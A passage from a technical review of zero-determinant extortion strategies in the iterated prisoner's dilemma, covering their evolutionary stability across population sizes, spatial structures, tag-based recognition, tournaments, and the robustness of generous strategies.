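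At p = c/b, the strategy is the limit that extortioners approach as χ grows. Hilbe and colleagues call it "Miser". With b = 3 and c = 1, it is (1/3, 0). The mutant's gain bp − c is zero, so every strategy earns 0 against Miser, including Miser itself. Miser is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because no lone mutant can do better.

The Miser strategy is not neutrally stable, though. Everyone earns 0 from Misers, so whether mutants do better than Misers depends on what each earns from mutants. Misers earn 8/3 from an ALLC player, while ALLC players earn only 2 from each other, so ALLC fails to spread. Mutants who use (1, 0.1) also earn 2 from each other because they cooperate fully among themselves, but they rarely cooperate with Misers, who earn only 0.38 from them. These mutants do better than the residents as soon as there are two of them. By the same algebra, any reactive mutant with q′ above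 0 beats the Misers exactly when its degree of reciprocity is above c/b.

### Where extortioners fall among the equilibria

Extortioners lie on none of the three line segments that make up the reactive Nash equilibria, and the proof by Lesigang and colleagues explains why. It rests on a way of writing a strategy's payoff against itself. A reactive player's partner can earn bp − c by always cooperating or bq by always defecting. If the partner cooperates in a share x of rounds, the payoff is the average of these two amounts, with weights x and 1 − x. When the partner uses the same strategy, x is the rate s at which users of that strategy cooperate among themselves, so

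π(S | S) = s(bp − c) + (1 − s)bq

For (0.8, 0.2), where s = 1/2, this gives the average of 1.4 and 0.6, which is 1.

One of the two constant replies is always a best reply, so a strategy is a Nash equilibrium only if this average equals the larger of the two amounts. That happens only when all the weight is on the larger amount or the two amounts are equal. This leaves three possibilities, which Lesigang and colleagues classify by the moves the players use against each other.

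| Moves used among themselves | Condition on (p, q) | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only cooperation | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b | p = 1, q up to 2/3 |
| Only defection | q = 0 and p ≤ c/b | q = 0, p up to 1/3 |
| Both | p − q = c/b | p − q = 1/3 |

The Miser's strategy meets the conditions in both the second and third rows. Lesigang and colleagues assign any strategy that overlaps in this way to the class with the fewest moves, which here is defection alone.

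Extortioners always defect against each other, so s = 0 and they earn 0, the payoff from always defecting. A mutant who always cooperates earns bp − c against them, which is more than 0 because extortioners have p > c/b. Strategies on the bottom edge of the square with p < c/b also defect against each other, but a mutant who always cooperates with them earns less than 0.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) extends to longer memories the result that an opponent gains nothing by remembering more than a reactive player does. If a player reacts only to the co-player's last n moves, the co-player always has a best reply that is a fixed rule based only on their own last n moves. When n = 1, there are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, alternate between the two, or repeat one's last move. In the running example, a mutant who alternates in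 a population of extortioners earns 4/7, halfway between the payoffs of ALLD and ALLC.

Mutants can displace a strategy even if it is an equilibrium. Lesigang and colleagues tested this in a donation game with a third move, a form of cooperation with a lower cost to the donor and a smaller benefit to the recipient. They drew 100 equilibria from each class and exposed each one to 100,000 random mutants. Mutants invaded equalizers more often than any other class. Equalizers correspond to the third row of the table, and the Miser's strategy is the end point of their line. So even at the edge of the extortion segment, where the proof stops applying, the neighbouring strategies are the equilibria that mutants displace most easily.

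### Winning every encounter and losing the population

Press and Dyson's paper includes the phrase "dominate any evolutionary opponent" in its title, and Adami and Hintze (2013) tested that claim in evolving populations in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. They mostly analyze equalizers and treat extortioners separately, and the two kinds of strategy fail for different reasons.

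An equalizer gives every co-player the same payoff f, including another equalizer. Let g be what the equalizer earns against some other strategy, and let h be what users of that other strategy earn against each other. If a share z of the population are equalizers, they earn zf + (1 − z)g on average and the others earn zf + (1 − z)h. Both averages include zf, so the equalizers do better only if g exceeds h. The first condition in the ESS definition is therefore always a tie, and the second determines whether the equalizer is stable.

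Adami and Hintze worked through an example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their equalizer cooperates with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.97 after being exploited, 0.02 after exploiting the other player and 0.01 after mutual defection. These probabilities fix every co-player's payoff at 2.

| Other strategy | Equalizer earns from it (g) | It earns from the equalizer (f) | It earns from itself (h) | Which spreads |
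|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | ALLD |
| WSLS | 2.45 | 2 | 3 | WSLS |
| "General cooperator" | 2.125 | 2 | 2.11 | Equalizer, narrowly |
| ALLC | 3.67 | 2 | 3 | Equalizer |

The equalizer outscores WSLS, which Adami and Hintze call Pavlov, whenever the two meet, but it has a lower average payoff in every mixture of the two strategies. Against a WSLS player, the equalizer earns 27/11, or about 2.45 (one passage of their paper prints the fraction upside down, as 11/27), while the WSLS player earns 2. WSLS players, however, earn 3 from each other. Their advantage in average payoff is 0.55 times their share of the population, so it is small while they are rare. Adami and Hintze found the same result for every equalizer of this family except those that always cooperate after mutual cooperation, which tie with WSLS players.

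Adami and Hintze confirmed this with the replicator equations, a standard model in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the difference between its payoff and the population average. WSLS players took over from starting populations of anywhere between 10% and 90% equalizers. The equations assume an infinite population and exact long-run payoffs, so they also simulated 1,024 individual players. In each time step, every player made one move against each of eight randomly chosen others, and selection replaced 0.1% of the population, with fitter players leaving more offspring. Opening moves were random. The average of 40 runs followed the equations closely, whether equalizers started at 40% or 60%.

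The contest between these two strategies shows that equalizers can lose, but WSLS is an ESS only within that contest. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an ALLD player facing a WSLS player receives 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which averages 3, the same as WSLS players earn from each other. ALLD players earn 1 from each other, while WSLS players earn only 0.5 from them, so ALLD mutants can spread.

Adami and Hintze describe a further weakness, which they call mutational instability. The general cooperator in the table is the strategy that populations evolved to in their earlier work at low mutation rates. It cooperates after mutual defection 42% of the time. Without mutation, the example equalizer narrowly beats it. To test the effect of mutation, they encoded a strategy in five genes, one for the opening move and four for the responses. All 1,024 players started as copies of the equalizer,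 and each gene of a new player had a 1% chance of changing to a random value. After about 500 generations, the ancestral lines in 40 runs had moved from the equalizer's strategy to the general cooperator's.

Adami and Hintze attribute this to the precision that payoff control requires. Once two of the four response probabilities are set, the equalizer conditions determine the other two exactly, so nearly every mutation produces a player who no longer fixes its opponent's payoff. The equalizers have to compete with a continuing supply of these mutants as well as with the general cooperator. Their margin over the general cooperator was only 0.015, so the experiment shows that mutation can overturn a slight advantage but is little evidence of whether it can overturn a large one.

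Extortioners are easier to invade than equalizers. Rare mutants among equalizers earn exactly what the residents earn, so the outcome depends on what the mutants earn from each other. Among extortioners, even the first cooperative mutant earns strictly more than the residents. Adami and Hintze conclude that an extortionate strategy is not even a weak ESS, their term for a strategy against which rivals do only as well as it does against itself, and which does better against those rivals than they do against each other. The one exception is the limit of infinite χ, which in the donation game is the Miser's strategy. They add that players who could recognise their own kind by some tag might avoid invasion by cooperating with each other.

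### Extortioners against four familiar strategies

Mutants that differ only in theory may matter less than the strategies a population is likely to contain, so Hilbe and colleagues compared an extortioner with TFT, WSLS, ALLC and ALLD in the donation game. The table shows the row player's payoff against the column player, calculated from Hilbe and colleagues' formulas with b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2. Two TFT players each get 1 because of rare mistakes.

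| | TFT | WSLS | Extortioner | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| WSLS | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| ALLC | 2 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 2 | −1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Extortioners and ALLD players earn 0 against each other and against their own kind, so selection favors neither and their shares drift by chance. TFT players also earn 0 against extortioners, but they earn 1 against each other. A few TFT players among extortioners therefore have an advantage, which is tiny at first because they seldom meet each other.

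An extortioner and a WSLS player eventually stop cooperating in the same round. After mutual defection, the WSLS player switches to cooperation while the extortioner keeps defecting. The WSLS player then switches back to defection, and the extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7. Either way, they return to mutual defection and the cycle repeats. The extortioner earns an average of 16/19 per round and the WSLS player 8/19, which is the 2 to 1 ratio that the extortioner enforces.

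WSLS players nevertheless displace extortioners. A WSLS player earns more than an extortioner against an extortioner (0.42 against 0) and against a WSLS player (2 against 0.84), so WSLS does better in any mixture of the two. Hilbe and colleagues point out that game theorists ordinarily call this dominance, meaning that one strategy does at least as well as another against every co-player. Press and Dyson instead used the word to mean that an extortioner always earns more than its co-player.

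Only ALLC players can coexist with extortioners in a stable mixture. In a population of cooperators, an extortioner earns 16/7, more than the cooperators' 2. Among extortioners, a cooperator earns 8/7, more than their 0. Each strategy does better when it is rare, so their shares settle where the payoffs are equal. If the share of extortioners is e, an extortioner earns (1 − e) × 16/7 and a cooperator earns e × 8/7 + (1 − e) × 2. These are equal at e = 1/5, so there is one extortioner for every four cooperators, and everyone earns 64/35, or about 1.83. In general, the ratio of extortioners to cooperators is c(χ − 1) to b + c. As χ rises, extortioners make up a larger share of the mixture and everyone earns less.

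| χ | Share of extortioners | Payoff in the mixture | TFT mutant | WSLS mutant | ALLD mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.83 | 1.60 | 2.08 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

WSLS and ALLD mutants break up the mixture, but TFT mutants do not. Hilbe and colleagues write that all three can invade it, but the payoffs in their own model rule this out for TFT at every χ above 1. TFT players and extortioners both earn 0 against extortioners. Against a cooperator, a TFT player earns b − c and an extortioner earns b − cp, which is more because p is below 1. TFT players therefore always earn less than the extortioners in the mixture.

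The same comparison explains why ALLD mutants always succeed. An ALLD player also earns 0 from extortioners, but it takes the full b from a cooperator. An extortioner earns less because it sometimes cooperates in return to keep its co-player cooperating, which is unnecessary with players who would cooperate anyway.

What happens next depends on which mutant arrives. If WSLS players enter the mixture at χ = 2, they earn more than extortioners against every strategy present, so the extortioners die out. WSLS players then exploit the cooperators and displace them too. If ALLD players enter, they replace extortioners for as long as any cooperators remain. The cooperators now meet more defectors and fewer extortioners, so they die out, and everyone left defects.

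The final state in that second case can still contain extortioners. Some mixtures of extortioners and ALLD players are Nash equilibria of the five-strategy game, although Hilbe and colleagues state that no equilibrium includes extortioners. In a mixture with a share e of extortioners, all residents earn 0, and an ALLC mutant earns bpe − c. With p = 5/7, this is positive only if e exceeds 7/15. A WSLS mutant needs an even higher share, 19/35, and a TFT mutant earns 0. If extortioners make up at most 7/15 of the population, nobody can do better by switching to one of the other four strategies.

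Nobody cooperates in these mixtures, so no lasting extortion takes place. A few TFT players are enough to invade, because they earn 0 from the residents and 1 from each other. The range narrows further if mutants can use strategies outside these five. A player who always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in a hundred does better than the residents once extortioners exceed about a fifth of the population.

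Hilbe and colleagues describe extortioners as catalysts of cooperation because they can become more common among defectors by drift and then allow cooperative strategies to invade. At b = 3 and c = 1, WSLS players in a population of ALLD players earn more than the defectors only if they make up more than half of the population. Extortioners can spread without any such threshold, and once they are common, a single WSLS mutant can invade. Hilbe and colleagues tested this by simulating populations of imitators with occasional mutations. When only ALLD and WSLS were available, most players defected. Adding extortioners made WSLS the most common strategy, provided the population was large enough. Adding TFT instead worked slightly better. Extortioners were never the most common strategy.

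Because the five strategies were hand-picked, Hilbe and colleagues repeated the test with ten million mutants drawn from all memory-one strategies. Each mutant either took over the population or disappeared before the next one arrived. They compared the time the population spent close to the extortionate strategies with the time it would have spent there if payoffs had no effect. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection worked against extortioners in populations of more than about ten players and favoured them only in smaller ones.

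In later simulations, too, large populations move away from extortion. Stewart and Plotkin report in *From extortion to generosity* (2013) that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies. Nowak (2026) finds nearly full cooperation in populations of 1,000 or more when mutations are frequent, in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*.

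## When can extortion persist within a single population?

The argument that any cooperative mutant can invade a population of extortioners makes four assumptions. The population is so large that residents almost never meet the mutant, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, players cannot tell whom they are facing, and extortioners respond only to the last round. Dropping any one of these assumptions can help extortioners, but even when extortion then persists, it is seldom an ESS.

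### Small populations

In a large population, extortioners earn nothing because they hardly ever meet anyone but each other. In a population of N players who all play each other, even one ALLC mutant adds noticeably to every extortioner's payoff. Let A be what the mutant earns from an extortioner. The mutant meets only extortioners, so its average payoff is A. Each extortioner earns χA from the mutant and 0 from the other N − 2 extortioners, an average of χA/(N − 1). The extortioners therefore earn more than the mutant exactly when

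χ > N − 1

Because A cancels out, the condition is the same for every mutant that earns anything from the extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues give the same threshold for WSLS players, who always earn more than extortioners when the population has more than 1 + χ members.

In the running example (b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2), A is 8/7. In a population of two, the extortioner earns 16/7 and the mutant 8/7. With three players, everyone earns 8/7, and with four, each extortioner earns only 0.76. Extortioners can meet the condition in a larger population by demanding more, but few demand enough. The reactive extortioners lie on the segment from TFT to (1/3, 0), and the third column of the table gives the share of this segment that meets the condition.

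| Population size N | χ must exceed | Share of the segment | Payoff left to an ALLC player at that χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 57% | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 9 | 14% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.3% | 0.03 |

This comparison applies only while there is a single mutant. In a finite population, players sometimes copy a lower earner by chance, so a mutant at a slight disadvantage can still be copied, and the payoffs may then favour both mutants. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* explains that stability in a finite population therefore requires selection to oppose a mutant's eventual takeover as well as its initial spread. The usual benchmark for takeover is 1/N, the chance that a mutant who makes no difference to anyone's payoff eventually takes over a population of N players.

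Stewart and Plotkin call a resident strategy robust if no mutant's chance of takeover exceeds 1/N, the chance a neutral mutant would have. They prove that no extortioner is robust in a population of more than two, at least when payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom. However high χ is, some generous strategy has more than a 1/N chance of replacing the extortioners.

For example, suppose that in a population of four, the extortioners use χ = 10, well above the threshold of 3, and the mutant uses (1, 0.1).

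| Mutants in the population | Each mutant earns | Each extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.41 |

A lone mutant earns less than the extortioners, but two mutants cooperate fully with each other and earn more. Under Stewart and Plotkin's copying rule, with a selection strength of 1, the mutant's strategy takes over about 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a neutral mutant.

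*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) shows that the threshold does determine the outcome when every mutant is very close to the residents. If χ is below N − 1, slightly more cooperative mutants tend to take over, and the population gradually reaches full cooperation. If χ is above N − 1, the population moves towards mutual defection, and extortion can persist. When mutants could come from anywhere in the paper's strategy space, populations cooperated more.

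Extortioners are safe from every mutant only in a population of two, because there they never earn less than their single co-player. Even then, extortion is not an ESS, since an ALLD mutant and an extortioner both earn 0. The smallest populations also don't favor extortioners in particular. A player's lead over a co-player is (b + c)(x₂ − x₁), so with only two players, whoever cooperates less earns more. Stewart and Plotkin found that defectors tended to dominate the smallest populations they studied.

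The ten-million-mutant test in the previous section showed the same dependence on population size. Stewart and Plotkin ran a similar test that also tracked generous strategies. In the smallest populations, extortioners were abundant and generous strategies nearly absent, although small populations return to extortion often rather than staying there. Larger populations spent more than 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than they would have by chance.

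In larger populations extortion does not last, but it can still catalyze cooperation, as described in the previous section. Hilbe and colleagues tested this in their model of small mutations by excluding every mutant close to an extortioner. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and most sharply in large populations, which then hardly ever reached cooperation.

### Fixed neighbours

A player who meets only a few neighbours is in a similar position to one in a small population. Whether this helps extortioners depends on how players change strategy. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed ALLC players, ALLD players and extortioners on a square lattice, where each player has four neighbours, and on a scale-free network, where a few players have very many.

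When players imitated neighbours who earned more, extortion failed on both. If b/c was high enough for cooperators to survive among defectors, extortioners died out whatever their χ. Otherwise the cooperators disappeared, and the remaining extortioners and defectors all earned 0. Their shares then drifted, usually until only defectors remained. Defectors had the advantage because they had been better at invading the cooperators and so started the drift in the majority.

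The result changed when players used a myopic best response. Under this rule, a player picks another strategy at random and adopts it if it would earn more against the same neighbours. With only ALLC players and extortioners present, the lattice settled into a checkerboard in which every player's neighbours used the other strategy. With χ = 2 and b/c = 3, the values in both Szolnoki and Perc's illustration and the running example, no player gains by switching. An extortioner earns 4 × 16/7, or about 9.1, from its four neighbours and would earn 8 as a cooperator. A cooperator earns 4 × 8/7, or about 4.6, and would earn 0 as an extortioner.

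Extortion lasts here because extortioners never meet each other. This coexistence needs both strategies, and it breaks down once players can choose ALLD, since an extortioner with four cooperating neighbours would earn 12 by defecting. Defectors then spread until the neighbourhood earns nothing, extortioners reappear among them by drift, and cooperators do well wherever extortioners have formed a cluster. All three strategies persist through this turnover. Without extortioners, cooperators disappeared under the same rule once b/c fell below about 12. With extortioners present, some cooperators survived even at b/c = 2, as long as χ was not too large.

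Szolnoki and Perc call extortion "evolutionary stable" under this rule, but it does not meet the definition of an ESS. When they started with a lattice full of extortioners, defectors appeared by drift, cooperators appeared because they earned more, and the lattice ended in the same three-way mixture as it did from any other starting state.

Extortioners do worse when more strategies are added. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), Szolnoki and Perc added TFT and WSLS to the three-strategy model. Under imitation, extortioners and ALLC players died out at every value of b and χ. Under best response, WSLS players took over the lattice when the temptation to defect was low. When it was higher, all five strategies coexisted, but extortioners were much rarer than in the three-strategy model, and changing χ made little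 difference.

Extortioners can also persist in a mixture under other rules for changing strategy. *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma* (2014) reports that extortion supports cooperation when players switch according to whether their payoff meets an aspiration level. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, simulated 2,000 players in overlapping groups of three, with b = 2 and c = 1. Extortioners coexisted with cooperators and a larger number of defectors, even though players changed strategy by imitation. One possible reason for the difference from Szolnoki and Perc's result is that these players copied only neighbours who earned strictly more. Extortioners and defectors who both earned 0 therefore never copied each other, which prevented the drift that usually removes extortioners. Shen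 and colleagues also describe extortion as evolutionarily stable, but their result is again a coexistence.

Strategies on a lattice can also coexist over time by taking turns. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses a 10 × 10 lattice and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. At each step one player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, with a slightly better chance for those who earn more. The analysis assumes that mutations are so rare that one strategy takes over before the next mutant appears. The whole lattice therefore uses a single strategy at almost any moment, and the calculated frequencies are the shares of time that each strategy holds the lattice.

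With only unconditional cooperators (ALLC) and extortioners available, the lattice consists of extortioners 40% of the time at χ = 2 and 44% at χ = 4, and the share approaches 50% as χ grows. Two strategies with identical payoffs would also split the time equally, so even the most demanding extortioners gain no advantage over unconditional cooperators.

Chen and colleagues then added PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy that other researchers had found with an optimisation algorithm. It is unbending, so extortioners earn less from it the more they demand. As χ grows, an extortioner's payoff against ALLC rises towards 4.33, but its payoff against PSO Gambler falls towards 1.82. PSO Gambler is therefore harder for extortioners to replace than ALLC, and better at replacing them.

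| Strategy | Share of time at χ = 4 | Limit as χ grows |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Extortioner | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| PSO Gambler | 39.2% | 39.0% |

Extortioners never reach the one-third share expected by chance. The differences are modest because payoffs barely affect who fills an empty place in this model. Chen and colleagues note that under stronger selection a takeover could take so long that the strategies would coexist, and their method would no longer apply.

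### Recognising one's own kind

Extortioners would not need a favourable arrangement of neighbours if they could avoid extorting each other. Adami and Hintze considered players who carry a tag, cooperate with anyone who has the same tag, and use a ZD strategy against everyone else. Their worked example uses the equalizer from the previous section instead of an extortioner, which fixes every untagged co-player's payoff at 2. Tagged players earn 3 against each other and 0.75 against ALLD players. ALLD players earn 2 against tagged players and 1 against each other.

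If tagged players make up a share z of the population, they earn 3z + 0.75(1 − z) on average, and ALLD players earn 2z + (1 − z). These payoffs are equal at z = 20%. Tagged players take over if their starting share is above 20%, and ALLD players take over if it is below. Each strategy is therefore an ESS of this two-strategy game.

The same calculation gives a stronger result for extortioners. In the running example, tagged extortioners earn 2 from each other, while an untagged mutant can earn at most 8/7 from them. Tagged extortion is then a strict best reply to itself, and therefore an ESS, as long as no mutant carries the tag. It also spreads among ALLD players from any starting share, because defectors earn 0 from everyone, while tagged extortioners earn 0 from defectors but 2 from each other.

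But once the tagged players have taken over, they have nobody left to extort. They all cooperate with each other, and extortion only serves to keep out untagged mutants.

Opponents can erode the advantage by learning to recognise their own kind too. Adami and Hintze's conditional defector defects against tagged players but cooperates with other conditional defectors. The equalizers must then make up more than 69% of the population to win. For the tagged extortioners in the running example, the threshold is 50%, since each side earns 2 from its own kind and 0 from the other.

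Mutants can also copy the tag. A defector that carries it earns 3 from every tagged extortioner, while the extortioners earn 2 from each other, so a single such mutant can invade. The extortioners would then all need a new tag, and Adami and Hintze expect an arms race in which no advantage lasts long. Tagged extortion is an ESS only while mutants cannot copy the tag.

Players might instead recognise each other by how they play, which requires remembering more than the last round. Press and Dyson's result that a longer memory gives no advantage applies to the payoffs between two particular players. It does not cover what players with longer memories earn from their own kind, which also matters in a population. Adami and Hintze point out that this kind of recognition is open to mimicry as well.

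### Selective extortion with longer memory

Some strategies appear to extort certain opponents and cooperate with others. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) needed a way to detect extortion from moves alone, because a strategy with a long memory has no fixed set of four probabilities to check.

Knight and colleagues count how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes of a round, which gives four estimated probabilities for that match. The ZD conditions for extortion have only two unknowns, α and β, so they choose the values that come closest to satisfying all four conditions. The sum of the squared errors measures how far the player's behaviour is from extortion, and −β/α estimates χ. A player counts as extorting only if the error is small and the estimated χ is above 1. ALLD,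 for example, does not count because its estimated χ is negative, although its average error is small (0.059).

The method needs long matches to estimate a player's strategy accurately. In one 20-round example, an extortioner whose true probabilities of cooperating are 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 appears to have used 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. Knight and colleagues therefore played matches of 2,000 rounds and repeated each one 60 times. Their estimates for known extortioners were very accurate, for instance 1.998 for a true χ of 2. If an outcome never occurs, they use the player's overall cooperation rate as the probability of cooperating after it.

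The method was applied to a tournament of 204 strategies with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A strategy wins a match if it outscores its opponent.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Score per round | Matches won | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| PSO Gambler (memory-one) | 4 | 2.91 | 21% | 13% |
| TFT | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| WSLS | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
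| Extortioner, χ = 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| ALLD | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The extortioner won most of its matches but ranked near the bottom, because it spent nearly two-thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The top scorers behaved very differently from extortioners when they played each other, but much more like extortioners when they played low-ranking strategies. This selective extortion emerged from training the strategies to maximise their scores, not from hand-written rules. A long memory seems to help but is not essential, since the memory-one version of PSO Gambler came fourth.

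Knight and colleagues also used the tournament scores in the replicator equations, starting with equal shares of each strategy and leaving out those that knew when the game would end. Only high-ranking strategies survived, and 39 of them each ended with more than 1% of the population. The survivors tended to behave like extortioners against only a few opponents. Statistics describing this pattern accounted for 65% of the variation in the final shares. In a separate analysis of finite populations, similar statistics accounted for 32% of the variation in how easily a strategy spread from a single player to the whole population.

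These are correlations within one collection of strategies, and the most successful had been trained for tournaments of this kind, so the results give little evidence of how they would fare against mutants from outside the collection. The selective strategies persist in coexistence, but their extortion looks temporary, because the top scorers do not extort each other and the weak strategies they do extort die out.

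## Is mutual cooperation the stable outcome instead?

Large populations move away from extortion, and in many simulations they spend much of their time near strategies whose users cooperate with each other. These strategies resist invasion far better than extortion does, because no rare mutant can earn more than the residents. But some mutants earn exactly as much, and once enough of them accumulate by chance, defectors can invade.

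### What holds cooperation in place

Cooperation holds only if players using the same strategy cooperate fully with each other and anyone who cooperates less with them gets a lower payoff as a result. Among reactive strategies, those between TFT and GTFT on the right-hand edge of the square meet both conditions, because they always return cooperation and their degree of reciprocity, r = 1 − q, is above c/b.

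The strategies strictly between TFT and GTFT are generous, and they mirror extortion. A player who always returns cooperation defects r times as often as the co-player, so 1 − x₁ = r(1 − x₂). If each player's shortfall is the gap between their payoff and the b − c of full cooperation, the two shortfalls are

(b − c) − π₁ = (b − cr)(1 − x₂)

(b − c) − π₂ = (br − c)(1 − x₂)

The generous player's shortfall is always χ times the co-player's, where χ = (b − cr)/(br − c), the same formula as for the extortion factor but with r in place of p. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, r is 5/7 and the generous strategy is (1, 2/7).

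| Co-player | Co-player earns | Generous player earns | Co-player's shortfall | Generous player's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC, or another generous player | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Extortioner, χ = 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| ALLD | 0.86 | −0.29 | 1.14 | 2.29 |

A generous player never earns more than its co-player, and an extortioner earns twice as much as the generous player when the two meet, as the extortion factor requires. But an extortioner in a generous population earns only 1.33 while the residents earn 2 from each other, so extortioners cannot invade. A single generous mutant among extortioners earns 0.67, while the residents earn 0 from each other.

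In games that may end, a player who opens with cooperation cannot avoid a small amount of generosity. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, show that a player can guarantee equal payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only if the game never ends. For example, at δ = 0.9, an ALLD player exploits a TFT player in the first round and earns 0.3 on average, while the TFT player earns −0.1. These payoffs are 1.7 and 2.1 below the payoff for mutual cooperation, so TFT is generous, with χ of about 1.24. If the TFT player opens with defection instead, the strategy is extortionate.

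Generous strategies belong to a wider family that the mathematician Ethan Akin called "good". Two players who both use good strategies earn b − c each, and neither can gain by switching strategies. Stewart and Plotkin show that the generous ZD strategies are exactly the strategies that are both good and ZD. WSLS is also good, but not generous.

Stewart and Plotkin's test, evolutionary robustness, is stricter than Akin's because it requires that no mutant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant would. In a large population where payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom, residents are robust if they earn at least as much as the mutants when the mutants make up a third of the population.

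The limit on generosity follows from the shortfalls. The most dangerous mutants earn the full b − c from each other but less than that from the residents. Suppose each mutant's shortfall against a resident is d, so the resident's shortfall is χd. When a third of the population are mutants, the mutants' average shortfall is 2d/3 and the residents' is χd/3. The residents do at least as well only if χ is no more than 2. For a population of N players, Stewart and Plotkin's exact condition is

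χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

This gives 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred. (Their paper defines χ as the inverse of the one here.) With b = 3 and c = 1, generous players in a large population can therefore forgive at most 2/7 of defections, although a strategy that forgives up to 2/3 is a Nash equilibrium. ALLD mutants are less dangerous because they earn nothing from each other. They are more likely than a neutral mutant to take over only if the residents forgive more than 4/7 of defections.

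Stewart and Plotkin also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players who could use only ZD strategies. The populations all started with extortion and, on average, moved to generosity. Among Akin's good strategies, those that pass the robustness test are all generous, in a sense that also covers non-ZD strategies. WSLS fails the test, and Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that selection favours as its replacement. Populations that could use any memory-one strategy nevertheless spent much more time near WSLS than chance would predict.

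### How neutral mutants undermine it

No generous strategy is an ESS, because ALLC mutants tie with generous players, as do many other mutants. Lesigang and colleagues prove that if players in equilibrium only cooperate with each other, any opponent who ends up always cooperating with them is playing a best reply, however much of the past that opponent remembers.

ALLC players do the most damage because their degree of reciprocity is zero. Defection starts to pay when the population's average r falls below c/b. If ALLC players make up a share a of a population whose other members have degree of reciprocity r, this happens when

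a > 1 − c/(br)

| Other players (b = 3, c = 1) | Chance of forgiving a defection | ALLC share above which ALLD mutants can invade |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0 | 67% |
| Generous, χ = 2 | 2/7 | 53% |
| Generous, χ = 5 | 1/2 | 33% |
| GTFT | 2/3 | 0% |

Drift takes a long time to produce such shares in a large population, but less drift is needed when the residents are more forgiving.

The same weakness affects every strategy in a repeated game without mistakes. Nowak recounts a 1987 result by Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum that no pure strategy is an ESS if several kinds of mutant can appear together, because some mixture of mutants does better than the residents. He stresses that this applies to populations of defectors as much as to populations of cooperators.

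No strategy is safe from the indirect invasions that García and van Veelen describe, in which a neutral mutant makes it possible for a third strategy to invade. TFT players who make no mistakes never defect against each other, so selection does not act on how a mutant would respond to a defection. Mutants who would not retaliate can therefore spread, and the difference matters only when a defector arrives.

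Defection breaks down in the same way. García and van Veelen's example starts with ALLD and a neutral mutant, suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies. In any mix of these two strategies, everyone always defects and earns 0. A third strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies. With b = 3, c = 1 and their δ of 3/4, it loses 1 in the first round against suspicious tit-for-tat and earns 2 in every later round, for an average of 1.25. Against ALLD, it loses 1 in each of the first two rounds and averages −0.44. The third strategy can therefore invade once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 26% of the population.

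García and van Veelen then ran simulations in which strategies could become arbitrarily complex. Each strategy was a machine with a finite number of internal states, and mutations could add or remove states, or change what the machine did in them. In populations of 512 and 1,024, average payoffs kept swinging between those of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They conclude that the way new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than the players' cognitive sophistication does.

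### What mistakes change

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, note that a neutral path out of an equilibrium always exists unless players sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes remove the equal payoffs that allow drift, because when even committed cooperators occasionally defect, a player's response to defection always affects their payoff. Whether this protects cooperation depends on which strategies then earn more.

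For reactive strategies, mistakes give ALLC an advantage. Suppose generous players with q = 2/7 fail to return cooperation 1% of the time. They then cooperate with each other in 96.6% of rounds and earn 1.93. An ALLC mutant that makes mistakes equally often earns 1.96 against them. Selection therefore favours the mutant, which could otherwise spread only by luck, so mistakes speed up the loss of reciprocity.

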